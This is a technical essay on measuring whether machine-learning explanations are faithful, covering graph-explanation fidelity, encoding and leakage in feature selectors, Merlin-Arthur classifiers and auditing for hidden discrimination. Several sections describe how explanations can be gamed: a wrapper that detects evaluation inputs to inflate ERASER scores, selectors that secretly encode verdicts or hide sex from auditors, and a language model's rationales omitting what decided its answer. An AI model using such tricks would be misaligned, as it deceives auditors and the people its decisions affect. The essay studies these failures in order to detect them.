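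The bound would apply to a particular conversation only if coverage held for its exact history of questions and answers. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so Chan and colleagues guarantee coverage only on average over histories of a given length. Choosing the next question by set size is therefore a heuristic. It raised accuracy from 65% to 83% in a game of 20 Questions with free-text answers. In a test on medical cases, coverage fell short for neurology, which had only 36 calibration cases. The questions in that test came from facts in each patient's own record, so the available questions could themselves reveal something about the patient.

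### Scoring part of a graph

Graph neural networks classify data made of nodes connected by edges, such as molecules, and an explanation is usually a small subgraph. *GNNExplainer* (2019) looks for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the model's prediction. There are exponentially many subgraphs, so it optimises a soft mask over the edges. The justification for this assumes convexity, which the paper acknowledges does not hold for neural networks. According to *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), a successor, PGExplainer, assumes that edges enter the explanation independently.

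GNNExplainer also optimises something slightly different from mutual information. In the formula given in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021), it minimises the uncertainty of the network's prediction on the subgraph alone, whereas true conditional entropy would average over all the complete graphs that have this explanation. Taken literally, the formula gives a high score to a subgraph even if the network confidently predicts a different class on it than on the full graph. The cross-entropy between the predictions on the full graph and the subgraph, averaged over new graphs, would give a valid bound on mutual information, because the network would then be another model that predicts the output from the explanation. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even a correct version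 would cover only sufficiency.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define a good explanation as a small subgraph that contains nearly all the graph's information about either the true label or the classifier's output. They also prove a bound on the difference between these two definitions. If a classifier errs with probability at most ε and an explanation omits ζ bits of the graph's information about its output, the same explanation omits at most ζ + h(ε) + ε log₂(k − 1) bits about the label, where h is the binary entropy function and k is the number of classes. With two classes and 95% accuracy, an explanation that omits nothing about the classifier's output could still omit up to 0.29 bits about the label. The proof assumes that whenever one graph's explanation appears inside another graph, it is also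 the other graph's explanation.

### Why ordinary fidelity scores fail

Researchers can't estimate these quantities directly on large graphs, so they use fidelity scores. Fid+ measures how much the probability of the graph's label falls when the explanation is removed, and should be high. Fid− measures how much it falls when only the explanation is kept, and should be low.

Both scores require running the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on. In a standard dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the explanation is a nitro group (NO₂) with two edges. The network never trained on two-edge molecules, so its output on one is weak evidence of how it handles whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* (2023) makes the same criticism.

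Zheng and colleagues make smaller changes to the graph. Their version of Fid+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, and their version of Fid− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each edge outside it with probability α₂. They set α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average over 50 random samples. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph doesn't change and every explanation scores zero.

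The proof that the corrected score ranks explanations properly covers only a narrow setting, and outside it the score is a heuristic. In that setting, a fixed pattern marks each class, the network's accuracy declines in a specified way on unusual graphs, and each explanation is either the right pattern or empty.

To test it, they damaged known explanations by varying amounts and checked whether the scores tracked the damage. A perfect Fid+ would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the ordinary score's correlation ranged from −1 to +1, and it was −0.19 on the molecules with one of the two networks. The corrected score's correlation was within 0.01 of −1 in seven cases, but +1 in the eighth, where the score ranked the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalised poorly on that dataset.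 If so, the network may not have relied on the pattern that defines the labels, and closeness to that pattern would be the wrong test of faithfulness.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) extended robust scoring to images, time series and text, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) finds that evaluations in graph research often still neglect the distribution shift. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that lightly adapting the classifier eases the problem, although the score then applies to a slightly different model.

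The correction also doesn't account for an explanation's size. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using the whole graph as the explanation gets the best possible fidelity scores. But requiring the smallest subgraph can also give bad scores. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores faithfulness by combining sufficiency and necessity, and proves that for some tasks a minimal explanation scores zero. For example, if a network checks whether a graph contains a red node and the graph has two, a minimal explanation includes only one of them, which is sufficient but not necessary, like either bit in the (1,1) example.

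## Can an explanation score well while hiding what the model used?

Suppose a model classifies half of a set of film reviews as positive and half as negative, and a selector explains each verdict by showing one token (a word or punctuation mark) from the review. The selector reads the whole review, computes the verdict, and shows a full stop if it is positive and a comma if it is negative. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector of this kind. Anyone who has seen a few dozen of its explanations can name the verdict every time. The explanation carries 1 bit about the verdict, which is the maximum possible, so it would pass the cross-entropy test for sufficiency even though the model did not use the punctuation to reach the verdict.

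The certificate isn't wrong, since the explanation really does carry 1 bit. But the bit is in the choice of what to show and not in the thing shown, which is called encoding. An explanation consists of the positions S that the selector chose and the values v at those positions, so there are two probabilities to compare:

P(output | the selector chose S and showed v) and P(output | the input has v at S).

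If v is a full stop, the first probability is 1 for "positive". The second is only 1/2, provided that full stops are equally common at that position in positive and negative reviews. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) use this gap to define encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if, for some set of explanations with positive probability, the label still depends on whether the selector chose S once the values at S are known. They state the definition for the true label, but it applies equally to a model's output.

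### Codes that nobody designed

Ordinary training can produce such a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train the selector and the predictor together. These include Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses k features, and INVASE, which penalises each feature shown instead of fixing the number. The paper proves that the optimal selector shows at most one feature per input if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with every feature shown. The selector classifies the input and signals the class by position, and the predictor learns which class each position stands for.

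An image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. When Chen and colleagues' method could show its predictor only one pixel per image, the predictor still got 96.0% of the digits right, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that saw the whole image.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs where a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. These random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. With enough data and training, it learns P(Y | the input has v at S) for every S. The auditor then gives it the selector's explanations. Its accuracy on the single pixels was 11.4%, barely above guessing. For INVASE's explanations, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. For Chen and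 colleagues' method, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0% on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart.

A perfect evaluator's average log loss is H(Y|E) plus the average divergence between the two probabilities above, because cross-entropy is entropy plus divergence. The divergence is the number of bits that a reader gets from the selector's choice and would not get from the values alone. For the full stops and commas, H(Y|E) is 0 and the divergence is 1 bit.

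A real evaluator's loss also includes its own errors, which could be large for very short explanations. Random masks leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models trained for each set of features and found similar results. Even a perfect evaluator couldn't recognise a digit from one pixel, but in less clear-cut cases a low score might reflect a poor evaluator rather than a code.

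The proposed remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor that has learned only from random masks. Its accuracy on the digits was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X came first almost every time. Their ranking is evidence that the explanations are useful to a doctor, but it doesn't show what the classifier used.

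### A hidden switch

Encoding can be harder to spot when the features shown are relevant. Suppose a model reads three fair bits, A, B and C, and outputs A if C is 1 and B if C is 0. A selector shows A when C is 1 and B when C is 0. The output always equals the bit shown, so H(f(X)|E) = 0 and the explanation is perfectly sufficient. The two bits left out give no information about the output, so H(f(X)|R) = 1 and the explanation is also perfectly necessary. Yet the explanation never shows C, and changing C would change the output on half of all inputs.

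In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient has chest pain, and a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan hides why the scan mattered. Jethani and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, jointly trained selectors omit features that, like troponin here, determine which other feature matters. On three synthetic tasks, Chen and colleagues' method included such a feature between 24% and 62% of the time, INVASE between 38% and 47%, and REAL-X always.

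EVAL-X has trouble with the three-bit example. Given only that A is 1, the probability that the output is 1 is 3/4, so a perfect evaluator guesses 1 and is right. It is also right on every other input, so accuracy doesn't show the problem. Log loss does, because it is 0.42 bits when it should be 0. But if an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding selector still has a lower log loss than selectors that encode nothing, such as always showing A (0.81 bits) or always showing C (1 bit).

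### Gaming the benchmarks

Hsia and colleagues tried to raise explanation scores without improving the explanations, starting with ERASER, a benchmark for language models. ERASER compares a model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the explanation alone and on the text without the explanation. They wrapped a classifier in code that detects which of these three inputs it has received, much as Slack and colleagues did to fool LIME and SHAP. The wrapped model behaves normally on the full text, but it reports full confidence on the explanation alone and zero confidence on the text without it.

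On film reviews, this raised the sum of the two ERASER scores from an average of 0.14 to 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. The predictions and explanations for real reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.37 without it. This trick doesn't affect EVAL-X because EVAL-X never runs the original model on masked text.

Hsia and colleagues' second target was EVAL-X. They took the classifier's verdict and showed EVAL-X the words in the review most typical of that verdict in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had reached it. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, against 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted a method as caught only if accuracy fell by 10% or more, so both versions passed. With access to the evaluator's weights, a single well-chosen word is enough to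 pass.

This attack is a harder problem than the full stops because "terrible" is real evidence of a negative review. The explanation is misleading only because the selector picked the word to match a prediction that the model may have based on something else. The attack also weakens the result that Chen and colleagues got with ten words per review. The classifier that read those words had not been trained with the selector, so it could not have learned an arbitrary code, but a selector that picked typical words to match the prediction could also have scored well.

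Puli and colleagues reply that EVAL-X with log loss is what they call a weak detector, meaning that no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. To reach that score, the shown values alone must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of which values to show adds no further information about the label. An encoding explanation can still score very well, and it can beat one that doesn't encode.

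I don't think this answers Hsia and colleagues' complaint in practice. Showing the entire input also gets the best possible score, and a limit on length can prevent any explanation from reaching that score, as in the three-bit example. The guarantee is therefore missing for the short explanations people want.

A strong detector would rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which starts with EVAL-X's score (minus the log loss) and subtracts α times the conditional mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose S, given the values at S. This measure of encoding is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. For the hidden switch it is 0.31 bits, and with their setting of α = 20 the score drops from −0.42 to −6.6. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −H(Y), which is −1 here, so any explanation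 that scores lower must encode.

The proof shows that for any two explanations, one encoding and one not, a large enough α ranks them correctly. No single α works for all pairs, because an explanation that encodes only slightly gets a small penalty. A large α also magnifies estimation errors. In a test on pictures of dogs and cats, where a patch of colour determined which of two animals set the label, a non-encoding explanation scored −0.61 nats against a cutoff of −0.69. Overestimating its encoding by 0.004 nats would have pushed its score below the cutoff.

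STRIPE-X did find encoding that other tests missed. When REAL-X could show only one patch of each picture, it always showed the animal that counted and never the colour. Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model released by Meta in 2024, to judge short reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. The score was −2.78 nats, again with the line at −0.69. (Free-text rationales can encode too, but these tests don't cover them.)

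### Leaks through the shape of the mask

Another common test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest in each image and trains a new classifier on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels must have been important. Retraining avoids testing the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, but it also lets the classifier learn from the pattern of deletions.

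In an early version of their paper, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), Rong and colleagues imagine a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good explanation marks the object. Deleting it leaves a hole on the same side, and the new classifier reads the label from the hole. Accuracy doesn't drop at all, so a good explanation gets the worst possible score. With M for the mask and X′ for the altered image, they split the information that the test measures into three terms:

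I(X′;Y) = I(X′;Y|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|X′).

The test is meant to measure the first term, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third offsets more of it the harder the mask is to infer from the image. If every deleted pixel gets a reserved colour, anyone can see the mask in the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right task, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits.

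ROAR can also score an explanation too highly. In the hidden-switch example, deleting the bit that the selector showed leaves nothing that predicts the output, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it hides C. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR is therefore not even a weak detector.

Rong and colleagues propose replacing ROAR with ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels with estimated values and some noise so that the mask is hard to detect. ROAD needs no retraining, and in one comparison it took 43 seconds while ROAR took 100 minutes. It addresses the bias caused by the mask's shape, and researchers still use it for that purpose, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), but it leaves other biases in place. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that explanations carrying less information about the model can get better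 ROAR scores. It also finds that simple processing that ignores the model often improves scores on both tests, because both favour blurry maps.

### Explanations built for a chosen class

Many popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that if the chosen class is the true label, the explanation can predict the label better than the entire input does.

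Suppose patients have each of two symptoms independently with probability 1/2, and the risk of returning to hospital is 10% with no symptoms, 50% with one and 90% with both. For a patient with only the first symptom, the risk given the full record is 50%. If the patient did return, an explanation of "returned" shows only the symptom that is present, which puts the risk at 70%. If the patient did not return, an explanation of "did not return" shows only that the other symptom is absent, which puts the chance of staying out of hospital at 70%. Either way, the explanation makes the true outcome look likelier than the full record does. Averaged over all patients, the log loss is 0.58 bits when predicting from one symptom chosen this way and 0.73 bits when predicting from both.

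By the data-processing inequality, this can't happen if the explanation depends on the label only through the input. Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label therefore stops the leak on average, but the explanation can still overstate the prediction for a particular person. If the model predicts "will return" for the patient with one symptom, an explanation that shows only that symptom still raises the apparent probability of return from 50% to 70%. In the paper's example, a discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent risk of readmission from 55% to 80%.

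In experiments on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes alike, many of the seven class-based methods predicted the true label better with some of the features than with all of them. An imperfect evaluator could explain part of this gain. But methods that provably can't leak on average gained much less over the full input, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

Those other methods choose features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input. For the patient with one symptom, that means showing both facts, since either alone is misleading. This reduces the overstatement of one class but does not rule out encoding, because REAL-X is such a method and it hid the colour patch.

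### Selectors that cannot leak

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) ask what conditions a selector must meet to rule out leakage. A selector has label leakage if, given the values shown, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label. It has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden features. Label leakage is essentially what Puli and colleagues call encoding. Feature leakage is broader, since a selector might reveal a hidden feature that has no bearing on the label.

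In their example, the input is two fair bits and the label is the sum of the bits. The selector shows the first bit for (1,1), the second bit for (0,1) and (1,0), and nothing for (0,0). Each input produces a different display, so a reader who knows the rule can recover both bits and the label while seeing fewer than one bit on average.

They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. This condition is demanding. Suppose a selector must show exactly one of two bits, and all four combinations occur. The chance of showing X1 may depend only on X1, and the chance of showing X2 only on X2. Because the two chances must add up to 1, if X1 changes while X2 stays the same, the chance of showing X2 can't change, so the chance of showing X1 can't either. The same holds when X2 changes, so the choice can't depend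 on the input. This argument works for any number of features, so when every combination of pixel values is possible, no leak-free method can pick the single most important pixel of each image.

Oosterhuis and colleagues accept this, and their method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. It makes the first choice without seeing any features, bases each later choice only on the features already visible, and never hides a feature once it is revealed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' sequence of questions avoids leaks in the same way.

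To test other methods for leaks, they built a task with ten fair bits in five pairs, where the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Without leakage, an exact prediction needs at least one visible bit from each pair, so at least five bits in total. TabNet, a popular selector, predicted the label perfectly from two. TabNet, INVASE, REAL-X and Chen and colleagues' method all did better than the best possible leak-free selector, which proves that all four leak. SUWR did not exceed that selector's performance. On a separate synthetic benchmark with new test data, SUWR also predicted better than all four, perhaps because a selector that can encode information in its choice of features has more ways to overfit.

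SUWR guarantees that its predictor received no information beyond the features shown, but it has to be built into a new classifier and doesn't explain an existing one. For an existing model, an explanation can be free of leakage and still be unfaithful. In the copied-feature example, a selector that shows X3 for every input can't encode anything about the input in its choice. EVAL-X would give it a perfect score, although the model uses only X1. Another remedy gives the selector the whole input but adds a second, adversarial selector that chooses features to mislead the reader.

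## Can an adversary turn accuracy into a bound on information?

Suppose a set of photographs has two classes, boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. A selector can show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. A classifier trained on these patches gets every photograph right, although the patches are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues use this example of encoding to explain why they add a second selector, which picks patches to make the same classifier name the wrong class. It shows a patch of sky for a boat, and the classifier answers "island" because it can't tell which selector the patch came from.

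The classifier can also answer "don't know". Once it trains against the adversary, that becomes its best answer to a patch of sea or sky, since either patch could come from either class. The helpful selector then gains nothing from its code and has to show something found only in boat images, such as the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this a Merlin-Arthur classifier, after a protocol from complexity theory in which a verifier, Arthur, checks evidence from a prover, Merlin. Here Arthur is the classifier, Merlin is the helpful selector, and Morgana is the adversarial selector. Earlier researchers had also used an adversary, but they assumed that features are independent and gave no numerical bound.

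Completeness is how often the classifier names the right class from the helpful selector's features. Soundness is how often it avoids naming a wrong class when the adversary chooses the features. Each is measured on the class where it is lowest. A guarantee needs both, because a classifier that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness and zero completeness. In training, the classifier minimises a weighted sum of its losses on the two selectors' features. The loss on the adversary's features is low if the classifier answers with either the right class or "don't know".

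The adversary also exposes the hidden switch, where the output is A if C is 1 and B if C is 0. The selector always shows the bit that C picks out, so a classifier that repeats the visible bit has a completeness of 100%. But A and B differ on half of all inputs, and on those the adversary can make the classifier answer wrongly by showing the other bit, so soundness is 50%. If the selector may show two bits, it can show C as well, and both completeness and soundness can reach 100%.

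### From precision to bits

The guarantee rests on precision. A feature here is a set of positions and their values, such as certain pixels and their brightness. If the selector shows a feature for one input, the feature's precision is the probability that another input containing it has the same class. In the example above, a patch of sea has a precision of 1/2. Precision depends only on the values shown, not on why the selector chose them, so a code cannot raise it.

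Averaged over inputs, precision gives a lower bound on information:

average information ≥ H(Y) − h(average precision),

where Y is the true class and h is again the binary entropy. With two balanced classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. An average precision of 0.9 then guarantees 0.53 bits, and a precision of 1/2 guarantees nothing.

The information on the left side of the bound is H(Y) minus the uncertainty about the class among inputs that contain the feature. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) describes it as the mutual information between the class and whether an input contains the feature. But the bound can't hold for that quantity, because a feature that appears in 1% of images can have at most 0.08 bits of mutual information with the class, even if its precision is perfect.

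### A guarantee against a perfect adversary

The first theorem fixes a helpful selector and assumes the best possible classifier against the strongest possible adversary. An input counts as a failure if the classifier doesn't give the right class for the helpful selector's feature or gives a wrong class for the adversary's. If the failure rate is ε, then there is a subset of the data, with probability at least 1 − ε, on which every feature shown has a precision of 1 and so determines the class.

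To prove this, we take the best classifier and remove every input on which it fails. Suppose two of the remaining inputs, x and y, have different classes, and x contains the feature that the selector shows for y. The classifier outputs y's class when given that feature. The adversary could therefore show the same feature for x and get a wrong answer, so x would already have been removed.

The restriction to a subset matters, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with a toy dataset of fish and fruit. One class has six images with a single fish each, all different, and one image with six fruits. The other class has six images with one of those fruits each, and one image with all six fish. The selector shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails only on the two images with six objects, out of 14 in total. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 1/2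 and it carries no information about the class. Without those two images, every feature determines the class.

With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the features would still carry no information. This is also encoding, because the crowded image contains every fish but the selector shows only one. The adversary can exploit the code only on the crowded images.

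### A bound for imperfect players

To bound precision on the full data, Wäldchen and colleagues need a measure of how closely a dataset resembles the fish and fruit example, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, or κ. In the first class, each fish appears in one out of six of the images that contain fish. The second class has only one image with fish, and it contains every fish, so each fish's rate there is 1. The ratio of the second rate to the first, 6, is κ for this dataset. In general, κ is the largest such ratio for any set of features, averaged over the inputs that contain them.

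The second theorem gives

average precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB)).

Here εc is 1 minus completeness, εs is 1 minus soundness, B is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, and α is the adversary's relative success rate. To define α for a given class, take the inputs that contain a feature the helpful selector uses to convince the classifier of that class. Among these inputs, α is the rate at which the adversary gets that answer on inputs from the wrong class, divided by the rate at which the helpful selector gets it on inputs from the right class. The theorem uses the lower of the two classes' values. The adversary therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to find misleading features about as reliably as the helpful selector finds good ones.

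The derivation of the formula starts with all of the helpful selector's convincing features for one class, taken together. At least a fraction 1 − εc of the inputs in that class contain one of these features. At most about εs/α of the inputs in the other class do, since otherwise the adversary would succeed more often than εs. With balanced classes, an input containing one of these features therefore has odds of at most (εs/α)/(1 − εc) of belonging to the wrong class. When the features are considered one at a time, the average odds can be κ times as high. Converting these odds to a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate εc term accounts for the inputs on which the helpful selector fails.

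Suppose the classes are balanced, completeness is 95% and soundness is 99%. The guarantee then depends only on κ/α:

| κ/α | Average precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

Above about 78, the bound allows features that are no better than a coin flip. The guarantee is only an average, so even in the first row, up to 12% of the explanations could show a feature with a precision of 1/2 or less.

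The table also assumes that the error rates are known exactly. If they are estimated from 10,000 test inputs of each class, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the soundness error. Adding the margin to both errors lowers the first row's guarantee to 0.56 bits and leaves the third row with no guarantee.

The test data may also be unrepresentative. If nearly all the boats in a dataset are on water, a patch of water is precise in that dataset but not in the world. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for this case, under which a selected feature is probably either informative or misrepresented in the data. An odd-looking explanation can therefore help locate a bias in the dataset.

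### Hiding discrimination in census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a selector could hide discrimination. The classifier had to accept men and reject women from census records, and the selector could show only one item from each record. The researchers removed marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex, and penalised the helpful selector for showing sex itself.

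When training had no soundness requirement, a moderate penalty was enough to make the selector hide the discrimination. It showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier learned to infer sex from which feature it was shown. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, the selector showed the sex feature again despite the same penalty. A penalty about three times as large made it hide that feature, but completeness fell to 45%, so the discrimination also stopped.

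Six standard explanation methods did worse on the same task. For each method, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier with a penalty on the importance the method gave to sex. These classifiers must have used sex, because they were more than 98% accurate and a classifier without access to it reached at most 75%. Yet none of the six methods gave sex much weight.

The result changed when the researchers put the two correlated items back. Even with the larger penalty and training for soundness, the selector enabled the classifier to tell men and women apart with 71% accuracy, mostly by showing it the relationship item. This is consistent with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. It also means that a sound classifier can discriminate even if the selector never shows it the protected attribute.

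The bound requires the least trust for small tables like this one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ never exceeds the number of features an input contains, so it is at most 11 if the selector shows one of 11 items. An adversary that tries every item finds a convincing one whenever there is one, so α is at least 1. With 95% completeness and 99% soundness, these limits guarantee 0.38 bits with no further assumption about κ or α. At 90% soundness, the level required in the experiment, the same calculation gives no guarantee, however high the completeness.

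### Handwritten digits

The second experiment compared the bound with measured precision, using pairs of digits from MNIST (2 against 4, and 6 against 9). The selectors could show only a limited number of pixels. The researchers estimated a feature's precision by finding every image in the dataset that contained the same pixels. For example, one feature from a 4 matched 13 images, all of them 4s.

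The bound was tight when the selector could show many pixels, but fell far below the measured precision when it could show only a few. One reason is that with few pixels, completeness tended to drop sharply for one digit and stay high for the other, and the bound uses the lower value. The bound was also looser when a trained network played the helpful selector and an optimiser played the adversary. The network had to generalise from its training images, while the optimiser could search each test image directly.

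The researchers calculated the bound by assuming that κ and α are modest constants, and measured precision never fell below it. They take this as evidence for the assumption, but say the assumption needs testing on more datasets. The evidence is weakest for large masks, where the bound looks best, because larger features appear in fewer images.

Another test, on five digits, measured encoding directly. By Fano's inequality, the classifier's error rate puts an upper limit on the uncertainty about the digit that remains after seeing the selector's features. If the pixel values alone leave more uncertainty than that, the extra information must have come from the selector's choice of features. Without an adversary, the classifier rarely made errors even when the pixel values had become uninformative, so much of its information came from the choice. With an adversary and a soundness above 95%,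 the measured difference fell to zero even for small masks, and the classifier made more errors.

The game has worked poorly on the pixels of larger image collections. Turan and colleagues report a completeness of 35% on ImageNet and 15% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ordinary classifiers reached 76% and 81% accuracy on these datasets. Soundness was above 96% on both, but a classifier can achieve that by answering "don't know" most of the time. Completeness that low makes the bound useless at any level of soundness. Turan and colleagues got much higher completeness by having the selectors choose among concepts extracted from the image.

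### Can anyone measure κ and α?

For most data, counting features gives a limit on κ that is too weak to help. If the features are patches of a fixed size, an MNIST image contains up to about 784 of them. With κ = 784, α = 1 and 95% completeness, a precision of 0.9 is guaranteed only if the adversary succeeds on at most about one image in 16,000. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

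Wäldchen and colleagues reply that the helpful selector and the classifier have to learn their strategy on training data, and an intricate set of misleading features is unlikely to work on new data. They also conjecture that finding such a set is computationally hard, even if the dataset contains one.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves part of this conjecture. In its version, a dishonest selector and classifier work together to use the least informative features they can while keeping completeness and soundness high. Finding the most deceptive choice is NP-hard. If a further conjecture about dense regions in random graphs holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than about m^(1/8), where m is the number of possible features. This factor is small, about 10 for 100 million features.

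A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to the worst case. The deception in the fish-and-fruit dataset is easy to find. Wäldchen acknowledges that the proof doesn't yet rule out deception, and that machine learning routinely solves classification problems that are NP-hard in the worst case. A useful guarantee would have to show that deception is hard to find on typical data.

The other constant, α, can be very small without being detected. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which each image of the first class has only k nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each image of the second class contains one of these sets of k pixels hidden among many other nonzero pixels. The selector shows the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 nonzero pixels for the second. The classifier checks the sum or counts the pixels and is always right. The sets of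 k pixels are uninformative, since each appears equally often in both classes. To exploit this, the adversary would have to find k pixels in an image of the second class that add up to the fixed number, which is NP-hard. A practical adversary would usually fail, so the measured soundness would be close to perfect.

Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data and recommend an adversary at least as powerful as the helpful selector. Turan and colleagues give both selectors the same architecture for this reason, but they say neither κ nor α can in general be estimated from data. They therefore use the theory to motivate their training method and do not calculate the bound.

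*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its simplified bound leaves out the constants κ and α, which amounts to setting both to 1. At 90% completeness and 90% soundness, this bound gives 0.28 bits. If κ were 5, the same measurements would guarantee only 0.005 bits. The paper's adversary scores each word or sentence by masking it alone, so it could miss changes that mislead the model only in combination.

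### Whose decision does the guarantee cover?

The bound concerns the true class, not the classifier's output, so faithfulness has to come from the system's design. Because the classifier sees only the selected features, the rest of the input can affect its output only through the selector's choice. High soundness limits how often that choice can serve as a code for the class.

Completeness can also differ from the accuracy a user would get. In the digit experiments, the helpful selector was an optimiser that searched for pixels supporting the true class, so it needed that class as an input. Completeness then measures how often there is convincing evidence for a known answer, which may be more often than the system would find the answer by itself.

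The faithfulness guarantee doesn't transfer to an existing model. An auditor could replace the true class with the existing model's output, and the theorem would then bound what the selected features reveal about that output. But in the copied-feature example, a selector that shows X3 gets perfect completeness and soundness even though the existing model reads only X1, because the classifier that uses X3 is the new one. Turan and colleagues also say their guarantee is not causal.

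### A proposal for auditors

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring. The system's own past decisions would serve as the true class. This makes completeness perfect by definition, as Wäldchen points out, and means the bound concerns those decisions. An auditor would run an independent adversary to measure soundness. If soundness is high enough, the auditor can treat the selected features as the basis of the decisions and check whether they include race, sex or close proxies.

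The auditor's adversary would have to be at least as powerful as the company's selector, or α could be small. The auditor would also need to confirm that this classifier made the decisions, rather than another model it was trained to imitate. The audit can't show whether a proxy such as relationship is acceptable, which Wäldchen and colleagues leave for society to decide.

Rare cases are a further problem because soundness is an average. Suppose a company accepts applicants with a degree and rejects those with a gap in their employment. For the few who have both, the selector shows the degree if the applicant is a man and the gap if the applicant is a woman. Sex alone therefore decides the outcome for these applicants. The adversary can expose all of these cases by showing the other item, but if they make up 1% of acceptances and 1% of rejections, soundness is still 99%, the level assumed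 in the table. Soundness would be zero if it were measured only on applicants with both a degree and a gap, but the auditor would have to know to check that group.

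## How well can mutual information be estimated in high dimensions?

The guarantees so far apply to decisions with a few possible values, where error rates or prediction losses are enough to bound the information. An explanation of a network's internal values, or of a long model-written text, might have to carry hundreds of bits. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a figure that large from a realistic amount of data. Estimates without a guarantee can be far off, and the size and direction of the error depend on the method.

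### A ceiling on what samples can prove

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from samples. Suppose a method takes N independent samples of two variables and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then if N is at least 50, the number is at most

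2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, whatever the distribution. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8, so the ceiling is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

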